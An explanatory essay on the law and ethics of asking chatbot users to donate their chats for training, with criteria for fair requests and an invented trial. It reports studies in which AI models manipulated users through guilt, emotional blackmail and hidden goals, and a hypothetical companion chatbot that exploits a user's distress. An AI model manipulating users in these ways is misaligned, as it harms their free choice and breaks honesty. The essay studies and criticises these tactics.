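California goes further in regulating how consent requests are designed. Its Consumer Privacy Act defines consent much as the GDPR does, but adds that agreement obtained through dark patterns does not count. State regulations require businesses to make refusing as easy as agreeing, and to avoid confusing language and toggles. A 2022 draft also forbade wording that "guilts or shames" consumers into a choice, but the state's privacy agency dropped that phrase before finalising the rules in 2023. Regulators can still argue that a shaming button impairs choice, even though no rule specifically mentions shaming.

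These standards apply when a business needs consent or when a consumer exercises a right such as opting out of the sale of data. Using customers' data to improve a product usually involves neither, provided customers would reasonably expect it. DuckDuckGo's survey makes it debatable whether people expect a chatbot to train on their conversations.

### Professions that ask for a living

Research rules address pressure more directly. The Common Rule, which governs human research that the US government conducts or funds, lets investigators seek consent only in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". The Belmont Report of 1979, on which the rule draws, describes undue influence as an improper reward "or other overture" made to get someone to comply. That wording could cover moral appeals as well as money. The EU regulation on trials of medicines forbids undue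 influence on participants, "including that of a financial nature", which suggests that it forbids other kinds too.

Neither text sets a limit on guilt, so ethics committees have to apply the standard case by case.

The Common Rule defines research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that trains a product and keeps the results to itself can argue that it isn't doing research in this sense and so doesn't need an ethics committee's approval. But if it also tells users that their chats will advance science, it is claiming credit for research without accepting the duties that come with it.

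British fundraisers work under the Code of Fundraising Practice, whose current edition took effect in November 2025. The Fundraising Regulator, which maintains the code, began work in 2016 after public anger about charities' methods. The anger followed the death of Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old volunteer who had received hundreds of charity mailings a year, although her family did not blame charities for her death.

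The code forbids "undue pressure" on people to donate. It doesn't forbid appeals to emotion, and a ban on those would rule out most appeals for starving children. Earlier editions restricted the use of guilt when a charity enclosed a small gift, such as a pen, with its letter. The charity had to be able to show that the gift was meant to strengthen the message, not to raise money mainly through financial guilt or embarrassment. The rule was aimed at people's sense of owing something in return, which chatbots can exploit too.

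Charity donors have two further protections that users of AI products lack. The regulator's Fundraising Preference Service lets people stop a named charity from contacting them, much like the flyer's opt-out box in the Chicago experiment. The Charities Act 1992 requires professional fundraisers in England and Wales who ask for money on a charity's behalf to tell donors about their own pay. A similar duty for AI developers would address appeals that don't mention what the company gains.

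### "Help improve the model for everyone"

Suppose an AI assistant's settings include a switch with this label, turned on by default, and the company does train on users' chats to improve its product. A separate page explains who reads the chats and how long the company keeps them.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | The default | The wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the company relies on consent | In force | Unlawful | Too little information by itself |
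| GDPR, if it relies on legitimate interest | In force; amendments proposed | Lawful if the company's interest outweighs users' rights and they can easily object | Open to challenge if it hides the right to object |
| EDPB guidelines | Final but not binding | A recognised deceptive pattern | Probably too mild for emotional steering; could be biased information |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force; replacement proposed | Unlikely to be enough alone | Unlawful if it misleads people about a transactional decision |
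| Digital Services Act | In force | Outside the ban for a private assistant | The same |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Possibly within the general ban | Possibly within the general ban |
| AI Act | Ban in force | Not covered | Not covered |
| Data Governance Act | In force; repeal proposed | Covers only registered organisations | The same |
| FTC Act | In force | Usually lawful if disclosed | Unlawful if false or misleading on a point that matters |
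| California's privacy rules | In force | Lawful if users would expect the training; otherwise it needs consent, which a default can't supply | Open to challenge if it confuses people about the choice |

The GDPR is the law most likely to prohibit the default. If the company needs consent, a setting that is on by default does not provide it, however the label is worded. The EDPB's guidelines use the term "deceptive snugness" for a design in which a company turns on the most intrusive option and relies on users not to change it. If the company relies on legitimate interest, the default is lawful unless users' rights outweigh that interest. To decide that, a regulator would have to examine the training, the safeguards and what users could expect.

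The phrase "for everyone" is harder for regulators to challenge because it isn't clearly false. A better model could reach every user, so the phrase may be loosely true, as advertising claims often are. If the company gave the improvements only to paying customers, a regulator in Europe or the United States could treat the phrase as misleading.

The best European argument against the label "Help improve the model for everyone" is that it describes a favour without mentioning that the company is already training on users' chats, or that users have a legal right to stop it. Under legitimate interest, the switch is how people exercise their right to object, and the company must present that right clearly. A company could answer this argument by keeping the appeal and adding a line such as "We train on your chats unless you turn this off".

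Suppose the company then changed the appeal, so that touching the switch brought up the message "Other people are counting on you" above two buttons, "Keep helping" and "Stop helping others". The company would still be disclosing all the facts, so the FTC would have little to object to. In Europe, the buttons would come much closer to emotional steering under the board's guidelines, and a consumer authority could argue that they were undue influence. Neither argument is certain to succeed, since the company could reply that each button is accurate and that refusing takes one click.

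## Criteria for a legitimate request

A company could probably label a button "Stop helping others" without breaking American law, but few people would call that a fair way to ask. The seven questions below set a stricter standard than the law. They are this reference's own synthesis of the arguments and evidence so far, and no regulator or professional body has adopted them.

1. Benefit: is the stated benefit true, and specific enough for someone to check?
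2. Gain: does the requester say what it gets out of the contribution?
3. Moral claim: is the appeal only as strong as one person's contribution justifies?
4. Refusal: is refusing as easy as agreeing, and does it cost nothing?
5. Distress: does the request avoid exploiting distress or attachment to the chatbot?
6. Use: will the requester keep to the uses it named, and can people withdraw?
7. Explanation: would the request still work if the requester explained its technique?

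A legitimate request must meet the criteria for benefit, gain, refusal, distress and use. If it fails any of these, people either didn't know what they were agreeing to or couldn't easily say no. Failing the criteria for the moral claim or explanation counts against a request but doesn't rule it out.

### Reasons and failures

A false benefit gives nobody a reason to agree, and people who take their duties seriously lose the most from it. A company fails the benefit criterion if it says that chats will help patients but uses them only to target advertisements, or if the benefit it claims is too vague to be proved false. "We will use your chats to train a free model that answers questions about diabetes, and publish its error rate before and after" passes, because outsiders can later check whether the company did so. An honest forecast can pass if the company calls it a forecast, even if the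 chats turn out to help less than the company hoped.

People decide differently about a gift and a trade, so they need to know whether the requester profits. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies the ways chatbots manipulate people emotionally, treats the pursuit of an undisclosed objective as central to manipulation. A company fails the gain criterion if it mentions the researchers who will study the chats but not the insurer that will pay for the model. Users may know that companies want to make money but not guess how this one does, and telling them takes one sentence. If that sentence would put many of them off, the information evidently matters to their decision.

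The strength of a moral claim should match how much one more contribution adds. In the earlier example of a filter for grooming messages, losing one user's chats caused the filter to miss one more message in every 100 million. So small an effect justifies mentioning children's safety to the user, but not telling her that children are counting on her. But if doctors know of only 40 people with a disease, each patient's records are a fortieth of all the possible data, and a researcher can fairly say that every patient's records matter. Overstating the contribution doesn't always make a request illegitimate, because requesters often can't measure what one contribution adds, and an honest one may guess too high. If the claim is so inflated that it is false, however, the request fails the benefit criterion.

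Agreement is weak evidence of what people want if refusing takes more effort. Refusing should take no more steps than agreeing, and people who refuse should keep the same features, without being reproached or asked again the next week. Silence has to count as refusal, so a setting that is on by default doesn't meet this criterion, whatever its label. A company may still be able to justify such a default, as hospitals may when they keep leftover tissue unless patients object, but it must defend the practice on its merits and can't claim that its users agreed to help.

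Someone who is upset, or attached to a chatbot, may agree to a request in order to keep its sympathy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) warns that users who feel understood are more likely to disclose more and, over time, to defer to the model's judgement. A request fails the distress criterion if the chatbot makes it just after the user has described a bereavement, or presents the contribution as a favour to itself. Asking ill people for data isn't exploitative in itself, since medical research depends on it. The maker of a health chatbot can ask them on a separate screen at another time.

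Some users may also misunderstand what they are attached to. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, quotes characters on Character.AI that claimed to be human when asked in November 2026. One was playing Oscar Wilde, so many users would take its answer as part of the role-play. But a lonely user who believed such a claim might think that refusing a request would hurt a real person.

Even a fair request stops being legitimate if the requester later uses the data for something else. The requester should name the uses, ask people again before adding a new one, and let them withdraw. A request to use data "for any purpose" doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a promise that the company can rewrite without telling anyone. Since a company usually can't remove what a model has learned from a conversation, it should say so before people agree, then wait a while before training so they have time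 to withdraw. Any buyer of the company should have to keep the same promises.

An honest appeal should still persuade people who know how it works. A company could say, "We mention patients because we think you'd want to know that this helps them," and lose little, but it could hardly say, "We asked while you were upset because people agree more often then." Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its chatbot to behave, includes a similar test. If Claude wouldn't feel comfortable sharing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset if they found out, that is a red flag for manipulation. The document permits appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It covers what Claude says, but the same test would suit the pop-ups that Anthropic writes itself.

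Explaining how a request influences people does little to show that it is legitimate, because some techniques keep working after people know about them. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications about nudges, which steer people's choices without money or significant restrictions. Telling people about a nudge didn't weaken its effect on their behaviour, and may have strengthened it. But 88 per cent of the results concerned defaults, and nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory. The American Marketing Association describes experiments in which defaults, including those for privacy permissions, influenced people equally whether or not researchers had disclosed the defaults' purpose. A company could therefore explain why it trains on everyone's chats by default and still collect about as many chats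 as it would without the explanation.

A request that fails once it is explained isn't necessarily illegitimate either. Some people resent learning that a message was designed to influence them, and may refuse a fair request for that reason.

### Four requests

The criteria are easier to judge in use. The details of these four requests are invented, although the toggle's label is OpenAI's.

- University data donation: researchers invite people to donate old chats to a study of chatbots' medical mistakes. They say that they will publish the results, that the study will help their careers, and that donors can withdraw until the analysis begins.
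- Training toggle: a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default. A separate page gives the details.
- Companion chatbot: a user says she has cried every night this week. The chatbot replies, "Tell me more. What you share teaches me to help other lonely people." The company sells subscriptions and trains on the chats.
- Safety-feedback prompt: a line under each answer reads, "Was this dangerous? Reporting it helps us protect other users." The company reviews the whole conversation and may also use it for general training, which the prompt doesn't mention.

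| Criterion | University data donation | Training toggle | Companion chatbot | Safety-feedback prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Pass | Fail: too vague to check | Fail: the company hasn't shown that the chats help anyone | Pass |
| Gain | Pass | Fail: the label leaves it out | Fail: the chatbot leaves it out | Fail: the company also gets training data |
| Moral claim | Pass | Pass: the wording is mild | Fail: one user's chats probably add little | Pass: one report can matter a great deal |
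| Refusal | Pass: people can ignore the invitation | Fail: silence counts as agreement | Fail: she has to disappoint a confidant | Pass: people can ignore the prompt |
| Distress | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass: the line is the same under every answer |
| Use | Pass | Fail: "improve" sets no clear limit | Fail: the chatbot names no limit | Fail: general training goes beyond the stated purpose |
| Explanation | Probably pass | Pass, but so do most defaults | Probably fail | Pass |
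| Result | Legitimate | Not legitimate as a request | Not legitimate | Legitimate if the company discloses its gain and limits the use |

The university meets the criteria because of how it treats donors. If it let a commercial partner reuse their chats without telling the donors, it would fail the criteria for gain and use.

A better label alone wouldn't make the request legitimate, because the setting would still be on by default. The company would have to turn it off by default, show users one clear request, and make sure that a refusal lasts. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), from The AI Downside, a small site critical of AI, reports that some users found the setting back on after app updates or plan changes, though OpenAI says it respects opt-outs.

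The companion chatbot's claim could be true, since chats with one lonely person might teach a model to respond better to another, and the company could test this. Even with good evidence, the request would fail the distress criterion because of when the chatbot makes it. The company could instead ask her some days later, in its own name and on an ordinary screen, and tell her who reads the chats and who profits.

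The safety prompt is the most justified request for users' help, since a single report can reveal a dangerous answer that the developer then fixes for everyone. However, the company takes more than it mentions in the prompt. It would solve this by offering two options, "Use my report for safety only" and "You may also train on this conversation", with neither selected in advance.

### Disclose everything, then ask again

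The trial suggested earlier, in which people who agreed can later confirm or withdraw, reveals more if the company first gives them the full facts and then waits a week. These figures for such a trial are invented:

| | Neutral wording | Prosocial wording |
|---|---|---|
| Users who saw it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agreed at first | 200 | 300 |
| Withdrew after disclosure and a week | 20 | 114 |
| Still agreed | 180 | 186 |

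The prosocial wording at first appears to be worth 100 extra contributions. Let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be the numbers who first agree to the neutral and prosocial wordings, and *r*₀ and *r*₁ the numbers who still agree at the end. The share of the extra agreement that survives is

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*a*₁ − *a*₀) = (186 − 180) / (300 − 200) = 6 per cent.

The neutral group is necessary because some people change their minds about any request. Here a tenth of those who had agreed to the neutral wording did, compared with 38 per cent of those who had agreed to the prosocial wording. Most of the appeal's apparent success therefore came from agreement that didn't last once people had the facts and some time. If 265 people in the prosocial group had still agreed, instead of 186, then 85 of the extra 100 agreements would have lasted, and the company could fairly say that the appeal had given people a reason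 they stood by.

The gain of six contributions is a difference between two groups, so the company can't point to six particular people. Some users who would have agreed to the neutral wording may have withdrawn because the appeal annoyed them when they learned how it worked. If so, more than six of the people it won over stayed. With groups of this size, the true lasting effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 28 contributions to a gain of about 40. But the gap in withdrawals, 114 against 20, is far too large to be due to chance.

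The trial also doesn't show whether the appeal or the missing facts caused the problem. To find out, the company could show a third group the appeal and all the facts from the start. If 190 of them agreed and 185 stayed, the company could keep the appeal as long as it added the facts. If 300 agreed and only 186 stayed, the appeal would be pushing people into agreeing even when they had the facts.

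Waiting a week without disclosure would prove much less. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. The shifts grew over the following two weeks, while the participants remained unaware of the chatbot's aim. The company should therefore tell users how it chose the wording, as well as who will read the chats, what it gains and how little one contribution may add.

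Disclosing an influence may not fully undo it. Carnegie Mellon University describes an experiment in which people filled in forms about life-prolonging treatment that had randomly chosen defaults. The researchers told them about the defaults, either before or after they filled in the forms, and then had them choose again without defaults. The original defaults for specific treatments still influenced people's final choices. Some of the 186 might similarly be keeping an answer only because they had already given it, so even 6 per cent could be too high.

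A company could easily run this trial with a few thousand users, two or three versions of a screen and a week's delay before training. The only contributions it would lose are from people who don't want to make them once they know the facts. If the results are good, the company gains evidence to show a regulator or an ethics committee. It should publish its plan in advance, because otherwise it could hide results it dislikes.

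### Testing the chatbot's own behaviour

If a chatbot writes its own appeals, testers have to examine many conversations, and they should give the model the same instructions as the real product. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, found that both harmful and benign instructions had a strong effect on the manipulative tactics of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Testers could then try short scripted conversations such as these:

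- A user refuses to share data and keeps chatting. Testers count how often the chatbot asks again.
- One user describes a bereavement and another a holiday. If the chatbot asks the bereaved user for data more often, or in more emotional language, it fails on distress.
- A user asks who reads the chats and how long the company keeps them. Testers compare the answer with what the company really does.
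- A user asks what sharing would achieve and what the company gets out of it. Testers look for invented patients, inflated figures and missing profits.

Existing tests could supply parts of this. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has 660 prompts that test models for six kinds of dark pattern, but it doesn't cover requests for data or consent. Yue and colleagues include a category called emotional blackmail, which covers pressure through guilt, but their scenarios concern matters such as shopping, politics and life plans.

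*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In some of them, Gemini 3 Pro tried to change participants' views on a public policy. When researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 per cent still did. If every reply carried that risk independently, a conversation with ten replies would have a 60 per cent chance of including a manipulative one. A company that tells its chatbot to get more users to share their data should therefore check the replies for manipulation, even if it didn't ask for any, and could adapt the study's method to do so.

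Counting tactics doesn't show how much they influence people. Appeals to guilt were among the most common tactics in Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, yet people whose conversations contained them were less likely to move towards the model's position. In Yue and colleagues' test, where a language model played the user, emotional blackmail was the tactic most closely linked to the simulated user giving in. The studies differ in many other ways, but this contrast is a reason not to rely on simulated users alone. Simulated users make it easier to find bad requests, but the company would need real users, full disclosure and a week's wait to learn how those requests affect people.

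Somebody also has to judge the replies. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies. They agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model doing the same job hardly agreed with them at all. Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model as judge, but they first checked it against thousands of human labels and relied on it only for the subject they had checked. A false statement about how long a company keeps chats should be easier to recognise than a guilt trip, so software may do well at checking benefit and use, with people reading the conversations in which a user is upset.

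### Two objections

Strict criteria could leave useful projects, such as a free model for a rare disease, without enough data. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review of research that reuses health records, found that an average of 84 per cent of people consented under opt-in procedures, compared with 96.8 per cent in the single study that used only opt-out. Taken at face value, that is a loss of 128 records for every 1,000 patients, and the missing patients may differ from the rest. AI companies would probably lose far more, because people trust them less than they trust medical researchers.

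Some of this loss is real, but a fair count should include only contributions people would have been willing to make. In the invented trial, the company loses 100 agreements at first and six in the end by giving up the prosocial wording. The criteria also leave room for persuasion. The maker of the free medical model can describe the patients who would benefit, explain why their records are scarce and ask warmly for help, and it can also pay people.

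A few projects, such as tracking an epidemic, may need almost everyone's data. *The Hidden Puppet Master* points out that steering someone away from a considered choice can benefit the population and still be paternalistic towards that person. If the need is that great, the organisation should argue openly for a law that permits using the data without consent, so that someone other than the requester decides whether the benefit justifies it. Regulators should also apply the criteria to default settings. Otherwise a company could avoid the criteria by never asking, which would put companies that do ask at a disadvantage.

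The other objection is that a company can meet any criteria on paper and still pressure users. It could disclose its gain in pale grey text, offer two identical buttons, and show the request late at night when users are tired. Telling people about pressure doesn't always free them from it. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Participants whose screens named its tactics and hidden incentives moved 3.3 points towards its position on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for everyone else. The warnings helped a lot, but participants who saw them still showed no resistance in about 40 per cent of their messages.

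This objection holds for any checklist that a company fills in for itself. It has less force against the reconsideration trial, which measures what people do once they have the facts. The company could still rig the trial by writing a cheerful disclosure or making the second screen confusing, so an independent body should write both and see the raw counts. The trial also misses people who refused and felt ashamed, so the company would have to ask them how they felt. If many felt selfish for saying no, it should change the wording, even if everyone who agreed is glad they did.
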